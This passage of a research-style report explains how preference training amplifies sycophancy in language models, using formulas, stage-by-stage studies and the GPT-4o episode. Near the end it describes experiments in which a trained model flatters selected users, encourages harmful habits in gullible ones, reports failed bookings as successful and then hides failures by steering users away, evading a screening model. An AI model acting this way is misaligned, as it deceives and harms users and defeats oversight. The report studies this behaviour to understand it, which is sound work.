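Here *π*₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model writes answer *y* to a given message, and *π*(*y*) is the probability after training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if training changed nothing and grows as the trained model assigns more probability to answers the starting model rarely wrote.

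The symbol *β* stands for optimization pressure, or how strongly training pushes the model toward highly rewarded answers. When *β* is small, the penalty is heavy and the model stays close to where it started. Xiao and colleagues use *β* for the weight of the penalty, so their *β* is the inverse of the one used here.

Exactly one way of distributing probability over the possible answers maximizes this objective:

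*π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) × exp(*β r*(*y*)) / *Z*.

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a weight, exp(*β r*(*y*)), that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. *Z* is the average weight over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The starting model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, so *π*₀ already includes any sycophancy learned then or earlier, and the formula describes only what optimization adds.

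### A worked example

Suppose the starting model accepts a user's false claim 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise. All agreeing answers share one reward, and all correcting answers share another. When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The gap between the two rewards is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and training multiplies them by exp(0.20*β*), where *β* is the pressure. At pressure 1, this factor is 1.22, which raises the odds to 0.52 and the rate of agreement to 34%. At pressure 10, the factor is 7.4, which raises the odds to 3.2 and the rate to 76%.

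| Pressure (*β*) | Agreement if 55% of choices favor agreement | Agreement if 55% of choices favor correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 2 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |

The last column shows that the same pressure turns a slight preference for either agreement or correction into a habit, because the mathematics is not specific to flattery.

Xiao and colleagues show that if the starting model is equally likely to agree with a user or correct them, training at pressure 1 makes it agree exactly as often as raters prefer agreement. At higher pressures, the model exaggerates the majority's preference. This happens even when the training algorithm works correctly, because the ideal solution itself tends to concentrate its probability when the penalty is weak, according to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

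A pressure of 10 is plausible, since Xiao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at settings equivalent to pressures of 1, 2 and 10. But pressures are hard to compare across projects because developers often rescale rewards, and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the pressure.

Training also magnifies small differences between groups of raters. At pressure 10, a 58% preference for agreement would raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 92%, while evenly split raters would leave it unchanged.

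Amplification could also explain the 50-point difference between models and people in *ELEPHANT*. If a starting model validated users as often as people do, a 55% preference would produce this difference at a pressure of about 11. Whether amplification did produce it depends on how often the starting models already validated users.

### What decides the direction

Real agreeing answers don't all have the same reward, and neither do real corrections. Shapira and colleagues' main theorem covers any set of rewards. Let *A*(*y*) be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false stance and 0 if it doesn't. Then

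change in agreement = Cov(*A*(*y*), exp(*β r*(*y*))) / *Z*.

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and here it covers the answers the starting model would write. *Z* is always positive, so training increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average weight. If *p* is the starting rate of agreement, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the theorem becomes

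change in agreement = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*.

In the worked example at pressure 10, setting the reward for correction to 0 gives *m*₁ = 7.4, *m*₀ = 1 and *Z* = 2.9. The change is 0.21 × 6.4 / 2.9, or about 0.46, which raises agreement from 30% to 76%. Shapira and colleagues also use these weights to calculate a penalty that would cancel the increase.

Under weak pressure, exp(*β r*) is close to 1 + *β r*, and the condition becomes simpler:

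change in agreement ≈ *β p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

The difference in parentheses is the mean reward gap. If it is positive, weak training makes the model more sycophantic. In the worked example, the approximation gives a rise of 4.2 percentage points at pressure 1, and the exact rise is 4.4.

To trace the gap back to raters, Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias statistic:

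*B* = the average of ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) over mixed pairs,

where *P* is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a pair. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, each logarithm equals the difference between the two answers' rewards, so *B* equals the mean reward gap. The statistic leaves out comparisons between two agreeing answers because they show which of the two is better without showing whether agreement is worth more than correction.

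A positive *B* means raters tend to side with the user, whatever the user believes. A dataset whose users are evenly split on a political issue can therefore still train a reward model to favor agreement.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single number, so it implies that raters who prefer X to Y 60% of the time, and Y to Z 60% of the time, will prefer X to Z 69% of the time. Real preferences, however, may not follow this rule. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which *B* is +0.32 but the best-fitting rewards have a mean gap of −0.07.

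They also prove a version of the result that allows for error in the reward model. Suppose the model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs are off by *ε* on average, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between *δ* and 1 − *δ*. Then the mean reward gap is at least *B* − *ε*/(*δ*(1 − *δ*)). If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a uniform 55% preference for agreement guarantees a positive gap only when the average error is below 1.8 percentage points. This is a demanding standard, but the gap may well be positive even when the reward model doesn't meet it.

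### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without training the assistant any further. In best-of-*N* selection, the model writes *N* answers to a message and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. Here *N* plays the role of pressure, and the corresponding theorem is

change in agreement = *N* × Cov(*A*(*y*), *U*(*y*)^(*N* − 1)).

*U*(*y*) is the share of the model's possible answers whose reward is no higher than *y*'s. An answer at the 90th percentile of reward has a *U* of 0.9. Raising *U* to a high power leaves substantial weight only on answers with rewards near the top, so selection increases agreement when agreement is more common there than among the model's answers overall.

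Selection depends only on how the rewards rank the answers. In the worked example, every agreeing answer outranks every correction, so the user sees a correction only if all *N* answers are corrections. The probability that the user sees an agreeing answer is therefore 1 − 0.7^*N*, which is 51% for two answers, 76% for four and 94% for eight. These figures would be the same if raters preferred agreement only 51% of the time. With real reward models the effect is usually smaller, because some corrections outrank some agreeing answers.

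### When amplification fails or reverses

Optimization amplifies agreement very little when the starting model is confident in the right answer. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.21 when the model agrees 30% of the time (*p* = 0.3) but about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. Shapira and colleagues write that such confidence "effectively eliminates" amplification.

That is true under weak pressure but less so under strong pressure. With the worked example's rewards, a model that initially accepted the false claim 1% of the time would accept it 7% of the time at pressure 10. Only a model that never accepted the claim would be completely safe, because zero multiplied by any weight is zero.

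Amplification can also fail when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons but strongly reject a few agreeing answers. Suppose that raters choose each of nine agreeing answers over a correction 60% of the time, but a tenth is so obsequious that they choose it only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but *B* is about −0.09 because their strong rejection of the tenth answer outweighs their mild preference for the other nine. Weak training will therefore reduce agreement, even though agreement wins most comparisons.

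This protection disappears quickly as pressure rises. With these numbers and a starting rate of 30%, agreement falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and only at pressures below about 0.1. At pressure 1, it rises to 37%. By then training has nearly eliminated the obsequious answers and replaced them with the mildly appealing ones.

Extreme rewards can reverse the direction in a similar way. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1. Nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0, but the tenth is exceptionally clear and has a reward of 2. Corrections have an average reward of 0.2, so weak training favors agreement, which rises from 30% to 42% at pressure 1. But the exceptional corrections gain weight fastest as pressure increases, so agreement falls to 33% at pressure 2 and 3% at pressure 5.

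The reversal can also go the other way. Suppose a tenth of agreeing answers get a reward of 2, the rest get 0, and every correction gets 1. Agreement then falls to 21% at pressure 1 but climbs to 86% at pressure 5. Strong pressure may therefore increase sycophancy even when the reward model favors correction on average. This case is more worrying because rare, very persuasive false answers exist, like those that Sharma and colleagues picked out with a reward model.

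### How often reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the mean reward gap in real reward models. They used prompts in which a user asks a factual question from an existing test, such as TruthfulQA or TriviaQA, and either offers a guess or challenges the model's earlier answer. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure."

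For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all 128. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

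On the remaining 60 to 70% of prompts, the average reward favored correction. Weak optimization against these reward models should therefore make an assistant less sycophantic on most prompts and more sycophantic on a large minority.

The exact share is uncertain. The instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, and they acknowledge that reward models may simply score an encouraging style higher. Some prompts contain no false claim to correct. In one, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, and in one of the listed templates the user's guess is correct. If those prompts count toward the 30 to 40%, part of the measured preference for agreement is harmless or even justified.

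The researchers then divided the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-*N* selection to a different model's answers. As *N* grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and less often on the others. Some match between the gap and the change was likely, because the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the answers. But they had measured the gap on answers that another model was instructed to write, and it still predicted the direction of the change.

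Shapira and colleagues also compared a fine-tuned model with a version trained further with PPO, a common optimization algorithm. The PPO version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts, which is a little surprising if reward models favor correction on most of them. The model's answers may have changed more on the minority of prompts where reward models favor agreement, or the reward used to train that version may have favored agreement more than the three reward models in the test did.

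None of these tests involved raters. They support the step from reward to behavior, but the step from raters' choices to the reward depends on the proof and its assumptions.

### What idealized training leaves out

The theorems that link raters' choices to behavior assume unlimited ratings, a reward model that can represent any pattern in them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. In *Lecture 9* of a course on preference training, Lambert lists a source of error for each assumption. The reward model may fit the quirks of a limited sample, it may be unable to fit raters' preferences, and training may optimize the assistant too hard against the reward model.

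Lambert describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that shows how such errors build up. A large reward model stood in for human raters, and smaller ones learned from its choices. When an assistant was trained against a small reward model, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large one peaked and then fell. So under strong training pressure, an assistant's behavior may depend on mistakes in the reward model that no statistic about raters would predict.

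Training may also stop far short of the optimum, which would limit amplification. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the rewards for a model's likely answers are nearly equal, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. Their minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in rewards, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes it ten times as long. A slight preference for agreement may therefore have little effect in a short run if the answers hardly differ in other ways.

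The exponential formula also leaves out how easily a model can learn each behavior. Lambert's intuition about the April 2025 GPT-4o update is that training always improves whatever is easiest to improve. Agreement may be easier to learn than accuracy, because the user's message often reveals the stance to agree with, while a correction requires knowing the answer. If so, an unfinished training run could produce a model more sycophantic than the formula predicts.

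Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured amplification during training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, for 1,000 steps on scores from an AI judge. The judge followed written criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, with one set favoring each value and another favoring its opposite. The criteria favoring social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong," although the request to write them had not mentioned sycophancy.

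The models trained to favor these values agreed inappropriately more often than those trained to favor the opposites. The difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. After 1,000 steps, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% for the first group and 36.9% for the second, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge.

This steady growth fits the theory, but it is far smaller than the 46-point rise in the worked example. The run was short, and its reward came from a judge rather than human raters. The researchers had also selected 20 values that were likely to encourage sycophancy. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

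## At which stage of training sycophancy appears

Optimization amplifies tendencies a model already has, so an assistant may have learned much of its sycophancy before anyone rated its answers. Researchers can check this by testing the same model after each stage of training. If the base model or the fine-tuned model is already about as sycophantic as the released one, preference training added little.

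Early results conflicted. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, recount that Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models already tended to agree with opinions users stated, and that training on human feedback neither increased this tendency nor removed it. In 2023 a blogger known as nostalgebraist ran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only later models, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, clearly agreed with the user.

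### Three open models, stage by stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case against blaming sycophancy on training for human approval. They tested three models whose developers had released a version from every stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

They used three tests. In SycEval, a model answers a mathematical or medical question, and then a user proposes a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. In Perez's opinion test, users describe themselves and their views and ask which of two positions the model supports, so a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%. The ELEPHANT score averages how often replies validate the user, how often they avoid direct guidance, and how often they accept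 the user's assumptions. All scores in the table are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test and model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SycEval** | | | | |
| SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| **Opinions** | | | | |
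| SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| **ELEPHANT** | | | | |
| SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change over all nine was only 0.3 points. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training.

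On the ELEPHANT benchmark, most of the increase in sycophancy came before preference training. The OLMo 3 base model validated the user in 26% of its replies to advice questions. After supervised fine-tuning, it did so in 84%, while people did so in 19%. Many of the base model's replies were incoherent, but even among the coherent ones the rate was only 47%.

The 92% figure understates the importance of preference training on the opinion test, because the neutral score is 50%, not zero. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above neutral after fine-tuning and 42.0 points above it after preference training, so 83% of that excess was already present after fine-tuning. For OLMo 3, the fine-tuned model had 68% of the final model's excess.

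The ELEPHANT averages also leave out larger changes on two measures, both taken on posts where forum readers had judged the writer in the wrong. Preference training raised the share of replies that avoided direct guidance from 66% to 84% for OLMo 3 and from 67% to 83% for Tülu 3. But it also made OLMo 3 less likely to accept the writer's framing of the conflict (70%, down from 88%), which partly offsets its increase in avoiding guidance.

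### The rise after OLMo 3's final stage

OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test came after preference training, during reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this stage, a model attempts problems, such as math exercises, and a program rewards answers it can confirm are right. Agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% overall, and from 75% to 93% on political questions.

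A program that checks sums would not obviously reward political agreement, but the developers' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), shows that this stage also included general chat. The stage followed the recipe for a sister model, OLMo 3 Think, in which a language model judged the chat answers, so it probably included a form of approval despite its name. Whether the judge caused the rise is unknown, because nobody has repeated the stage without the chat portion and measured the difference.

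### What the training data contains

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the data. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the activations for answers that agreed with the user and answers that disagreed, using 450 opinion questions. They treated the average difference, which is a direction in the space of possible activations, as a marker of sycophancy.

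To check the marker, the researchers pushed each model's activations along that direction and had a judge rate the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The score rose from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 in OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each training example activated the direction.

Fine-tuning examples and preferred answers had similar average sycophancy scores, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference pairs. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy at this stage.

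This is weaker evidence than the tests of behavior, because the marker seems to respond to more than sycophancy. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three of the four highest-scoring datasets are made up of math or programming exercises. One typical example is a problem about how much Mr. Johnson will pay to take his three children to the pool and buy snacks, and the answer does the arithmetic without any flattery. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples often mention named people and use words such as "glad" and "fun," so the marker may partly detect a cheerful tone.

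Counting examples is also of little use for understanding preference training, which teaches a model through the difference between two answers. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on the marker than the rejected ones. If the marker is valid, the comparisons favored sycophancy, even though the models often became less sycophantic.

Yang and colleagues ran the same check on human choices, using pairs of replies from Reddit. The reply that users preferred scored higher in 52% to 53% of pairs, a slight preference like those in Meta's audit of rater choices.

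### Influence and firmness

A model may change its answer because it gives the user's suggestion a lot of weight or because it had little confidence in its original answer. Yao and colleagues measured these separately in 13 versions of open models from five families: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They used multiple-choice questions, for which they could read the probability a model gives each option.

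Let *p*(own) be the probability of the model's own answer and *p*(suggested) that of the answer someone suggests. The firmness of the model's answer is

firmness = ln(*p*(own) / *p*(suggested)).

The push is the amount of firmness that the suggestion removes:

push = firmness before the suggestion − firmness after it.

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original firmness. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 60% to its own answer and 20% to the suggested one, while another assigns 97% and 1%. Their firmness is 1.1 and 4.6, respectively. A push of 2 makes the first model switch, but the second model's own answer is still 13 times as likely as the suggested one. The suggestion influenced both models equally, but only the first would be classified as sycophantic in a test that counts changed answers.

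Training after the base stage multiplied the typical lead of a model's top answer by 2 to 20. Accuracy rose far less, by a few points on three of the four question sets and by up to 17 points on the fourth. Because of the larger lead, released models changed their answers less often than base models when a prompt contained a wrong suggestion, but they did not necessarily give the suggestion less weight. The larger lead also makes a model's own mistakes harder to correct.

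### Deference in base models

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave some sources more weight than others, such as a professor over a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of sources for each model family on each of four question sets. The released model ranked the two sources in the same order as its base model in 196 of 200 comparisons.

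Some of this influence does not depend on trust, because a model is more likely to write a letter that merely appears in its prompt. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no evidence for any answer, but it had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer is B.

The ranking also does not look entirely like careful weighing of evidence, because a user who insisted on an answer generally had more influence than a professor who did, even in base models. Later training often strengthened these effects. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the extra influence of a professor or the user over a bare mention grew from about 1 unit of push to between 2 and 4, while in the Llama family it hardly changed.

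These results support Perez's side of the early dispute, as do the opinion scores of 71% to 72% for Yang and colleagues' base models. They do not explain nostalgebraist's result, which came from the same kind of test. OpenAI's base models may have learned something else from their training text.

### Giving in to an objection

Base models behaved differently when the user objected to an answer they had already given. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which gives no reason and suggests no alternative. OLMo 2's base model then stopped giving usable answers, but the other three mostly kept theirs, abandoning at most 20% at nearly every level of firmness and almost none of their firmest.

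Every version trained further from a base model gave in more often than the base model did. The released models dropped more than half of their least firm answers and 6% to 52% of their firmest. Sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then weakened it in Tülu 3, while each further stage strengthened it in OLMo 2.

When the user instead replied "I think the answer is B," naming a wrong option, the later versions changed their answers in 61% to 100% of cases. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12% to 52% of their answers. OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would keep a firm answer more often than a shaky one. The released Qwen2.5 model did this, changing only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

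The contrast with base models is less clear when the user names an alternative answer, because Llama 3.1's base model also switched about half the time, no matter how firm its answer was. Yao and colleagues' conclusion that later training produces this behavior therefore rests mainly on cases where the user objects without naming an alternative.

Their distinction also helps explain why base models did so badly on SycEval. Half of SycEval's wrong suggestions appear before the question and half after the model has answered, so its score combines deferring to a claim with giving in to an objection. Every suggestion also names an alternative answer. A base model with weakly held answers can score high for sycophancy on such a test without having learned to placate anyone.

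### Whose approval the models learned from

Yang and colleagues argue that human preferences may contribute less to sycophancy than developers' choices of training data. They cannot test this directly with their models, because people did not choose the preferred answers.

For about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of models. For nearly all the rest, the developers always labeled an answer from Qwen3-32B, a large model, as better than one from Qwen3-0.6B, a small one. This rule involves no approval, since nobody compares the two answers. A GPT model also judged Tülu 3's pairs. SmolLM3's developers trained it on those pairs and on others made with the same two Qwen models.

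The type of training also matters. All three models were trained with direct preference optimization or a close variant, which uses a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas online training scores new answers as the assistant writes them. The amplification Shapira and colleagues described also requires a preference for agreement, which these sets may not have contained.

Perez and colleagues found that training on human feedback barely changed how often models agreed with users' opinions. But OpenAI's April 2025 update, which relied partly on thumbs-up ratings from users, made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Later training can therefore add a good deal of sycophancy, whatever an assistant learned earlier.

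Size is another limitation, since the models companies offer to the public probably have far more than 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues repeated part of their study on models with up to 72 billion and found that suggestions had a similar influence at every size, and that later training still made answers firmer. Nobody has published a comparable stage-by-stage record for a leading commercial assistant.

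### Sycophancy inherited from other models

Supervised fine-tuning can pass on the effects of training on human approval if the example answers come from a model trained that way. This may have happened in OLMo 3. *Olmo 3* reports replacing example answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data for their models came from systems that had already undergone preference training, and that they could not measure its influence. A rise in sycophancy during fine-tuning could therefore come from what another model learned from approval.

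Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that sycophancy can pass from one model to another through answers that contain no visible sign of it. They asked models 1,000 factual questions and challenged the correct answers in 11 ways, without naming an alternative. OLMo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. The rate stayed about the same after the final stage.

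By this measure, the fine-tuned model's score was only 38% of the later score, far below the 92% in Yang and colleagues' study. On SycEval, the score rose much less between the same two versions of OLMo 3, from 60.5% to 63.8%. It rose 6.6 points on mathematical questions but fell 4.5 points on medical ones, where the model had already been giving in 87% of the time. The effect of preference training therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure sycophancy.

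A preference for agreement in the data did not cause OLMo 3's rise. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. Preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user about equally often (5.9% and 6.4%). When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The model learned to give in even though these comparisons favored correcting the user.

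Blank and colleagues traced the rise to the two Qwen models that wrote many of the answers. When challenged, the large one gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one. Preference training rewards whatever makes an answer more like the large model's and less like the small model's. The model being trained can also pick up tendencies that go with that style, even if no example displays them.

The researchers then swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers always won. The trained model now gave in only 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% under the original labels. They also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers, meaning the models that write the preferred and rejected answers. If *s*(preferred) and *s*(rejected) are how often the two teachers give in, then

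ln(*s*(preferred) / *s*(rejected))

accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. For the two Qwen models this number is about 3.1, and swapping the labels makes it −3.1.

The official version of Tülu 3 gave in slightly less often after preference training, but the rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues rewrote its preference data with the two Qwen models. In OLMo 3, training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged produced less than half of the full rise. A judge choosing among responses from many models is less likely to favor one very sycophantic teacher every time.

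Blank and colleagues filtered out the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy, but the model gave in about as often as before. The influence was spread so widely that a random 75,000 of the pairs written by the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full effect.

These experiments show that a teacher's sycophancy can pass to a student during preference training. The evidence that it can also pass through imitation during supervised fine-tuning is weaker. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only to imitate the preferred answers, it gave in somewhat more often, but the increase was less than half as large as with preference training. The experiments did not examine how Qwen3-32B became sycophantic, so the idea that the teachers learned sycophancy from human approval is conjecture.

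Human approval could influence a model even earlier, through pretraining. Text collected from the internet since late 2022 contains many conversations with ChatGPT, so a recent base model may have learned how an approval-trained assistant talks before its own developers train it to be an assistant. This could account for some of the agreement in the base models of OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, though no study has measured how much.

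The base models that Perez and colleagues tested predate ChatGPT, so their sycophancy cannot have come from ChatGPT's output in the training data. They learned from text written almost entirely by people, who often write to others who share their views or whose favor they want. Some of the agreement the models picked up may have been ordinary human ingratiation.

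## Selective and less visible flattery in trained models

Training on approval discourages flattery only when the flattery lowers ratings. It may therefore preserve, or even reinforce, flattery that raters don't recognize and flattery that goes only to people who enjoy it. Both would be hard to detect with most sycophancy tests, which put the same questions to every model and count how often it agrees. A company's tests can miss even obvious and indiscriminate flattery, as happened with ChatGPT in April 2025.

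### How obvious flattery passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI first explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that it had been trying to make the model's default personality more intuitive and had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Later that week, it added that the update had combined several changes, including the new reward from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a different use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

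The update had done well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each new model said that this one felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, despite the experts' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call."

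The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that the flattery had become over the top, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

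The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the update had partly trained the model for that. The experts were better placed to notice the flattery because they knew how earlier versions behaved. People who read the gag-gift exchange on Reddit were too, because the flattery was directed at someone else.

Experts and bystanders can only react to flattery that is crude or frequent enough to notice. If the update had added one well-chosen compliment to every fiftieth reply, ratings might still have risen, and probably nobody would have complained. Checks that missed a much larger change would almost certainly have missed this one, though the episode is not evidence that such subtle flattery exists.

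Training on real users' reactions has produced at least one habit that can be hard to notice in a single reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for replies likely to earn a "Love" reaction, and it began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!" The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when this reward had a moderate weight and to 2.8% when it had a large one. With the large weight, some replies repeated "bye" so many times that anyone would notice. Replies didn't do this with the moderate weight, so the researchers could detect the increase only by counting across many replies.

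### Learning whom to please

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can learn to please some people and not others. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to simulated users, most of them played by another copy of the same model. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, used these labels to adjust the model, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

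The users discussed a bad habit with a therapy chatbot, asked whether to try something risky, raised political questions, or wanted to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. At first, every user gave harmful or deceptive replies good ratings if the replies were pleasant enough. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the habit, nudge people toward the risky choice, endorse extreme opinions, and report failed bookings as successful.

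A model rewarded for bad behavior will usually learn it, so the next experiment is more informative. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable," meaning that these users rewarded encouragement of a harmful habit. The other 98% rewarded sound advice. Each conversation began with a short user profile, and the gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged the gameable users' harmful habits but still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

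An example with invented numbers shows why such a small minority can matter. Suppose encouragement gains one point with the 2% of users who are gameable and loses one with anyone else. A model that can't tell users apart scores best by never encouraging anyone. Now suppose 90% of gameable users have some trait in their profile, and only 1% of other users do. Among people with that trait, the gameable share is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.0098), or about 65%, so encouraging them gains 0.29 points on average. Whether selective flattery raises the model's average score therefore depends far more on how well the trait identifies gameable users than on how many there are.

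The cue a model uses to identify gameable users can be arbitrary. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, their profiles differed from the others' only in listing red instead of blue as their favorite color. The model learned to encourage the people who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles called them gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" makes a model more careful at first. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, the model had to infer from the conversation which users were gameable. In that setting, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

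Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and on a test for toxic language. When only 2% of users were gameable, no difference remained, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues. Reading transcripts could miss the change too. If the model misbehaved with every gameable user and nobody else, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

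The booking task provides the most direct evidence that training can favor less visible behavior. Williams and colleagues had a second model screen out harmful conversations before training. The assistant stopped claiming false bookings but started steering people away from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Both tactics avoid admitting the error that users disliked, but the screening model detected only the false claims, so training favored the steering. Similarly, raters who dislike gushing can still reward a well-placed compliment.

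The main weakness of these experiments is that no real person rated anything. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users gameable, and some of the situations are artificial, such as the tool that never works. Real users rate few of their conversations and do so inconsistently, so a model might need far more data to find a 2% minority. Harmful behavior also emerged in the Gemma 2 family, but its largest model has 27 billion parameters, which is still small.

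Simulated users can also reward things their designers didn't intend. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) again simulates gameable users and analyzes what they reward. Those who wanted encouragement rated hedging and deflection lower and replies that asked questions higher. Some of what looks like skill at exploiting vulnerable people may therefore be a style that the simulator happens to rate highly.

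Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to target than users. A model usually has no information about the stranger who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. The exceptions are raters who write the messages themselves, as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did. A thumbs-up from a user comes from the person whose messages, and perhaps stored profile, the model has just processed, so the model can learn from it what pleases particular kinds of users.

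### Mistakes that raters approve

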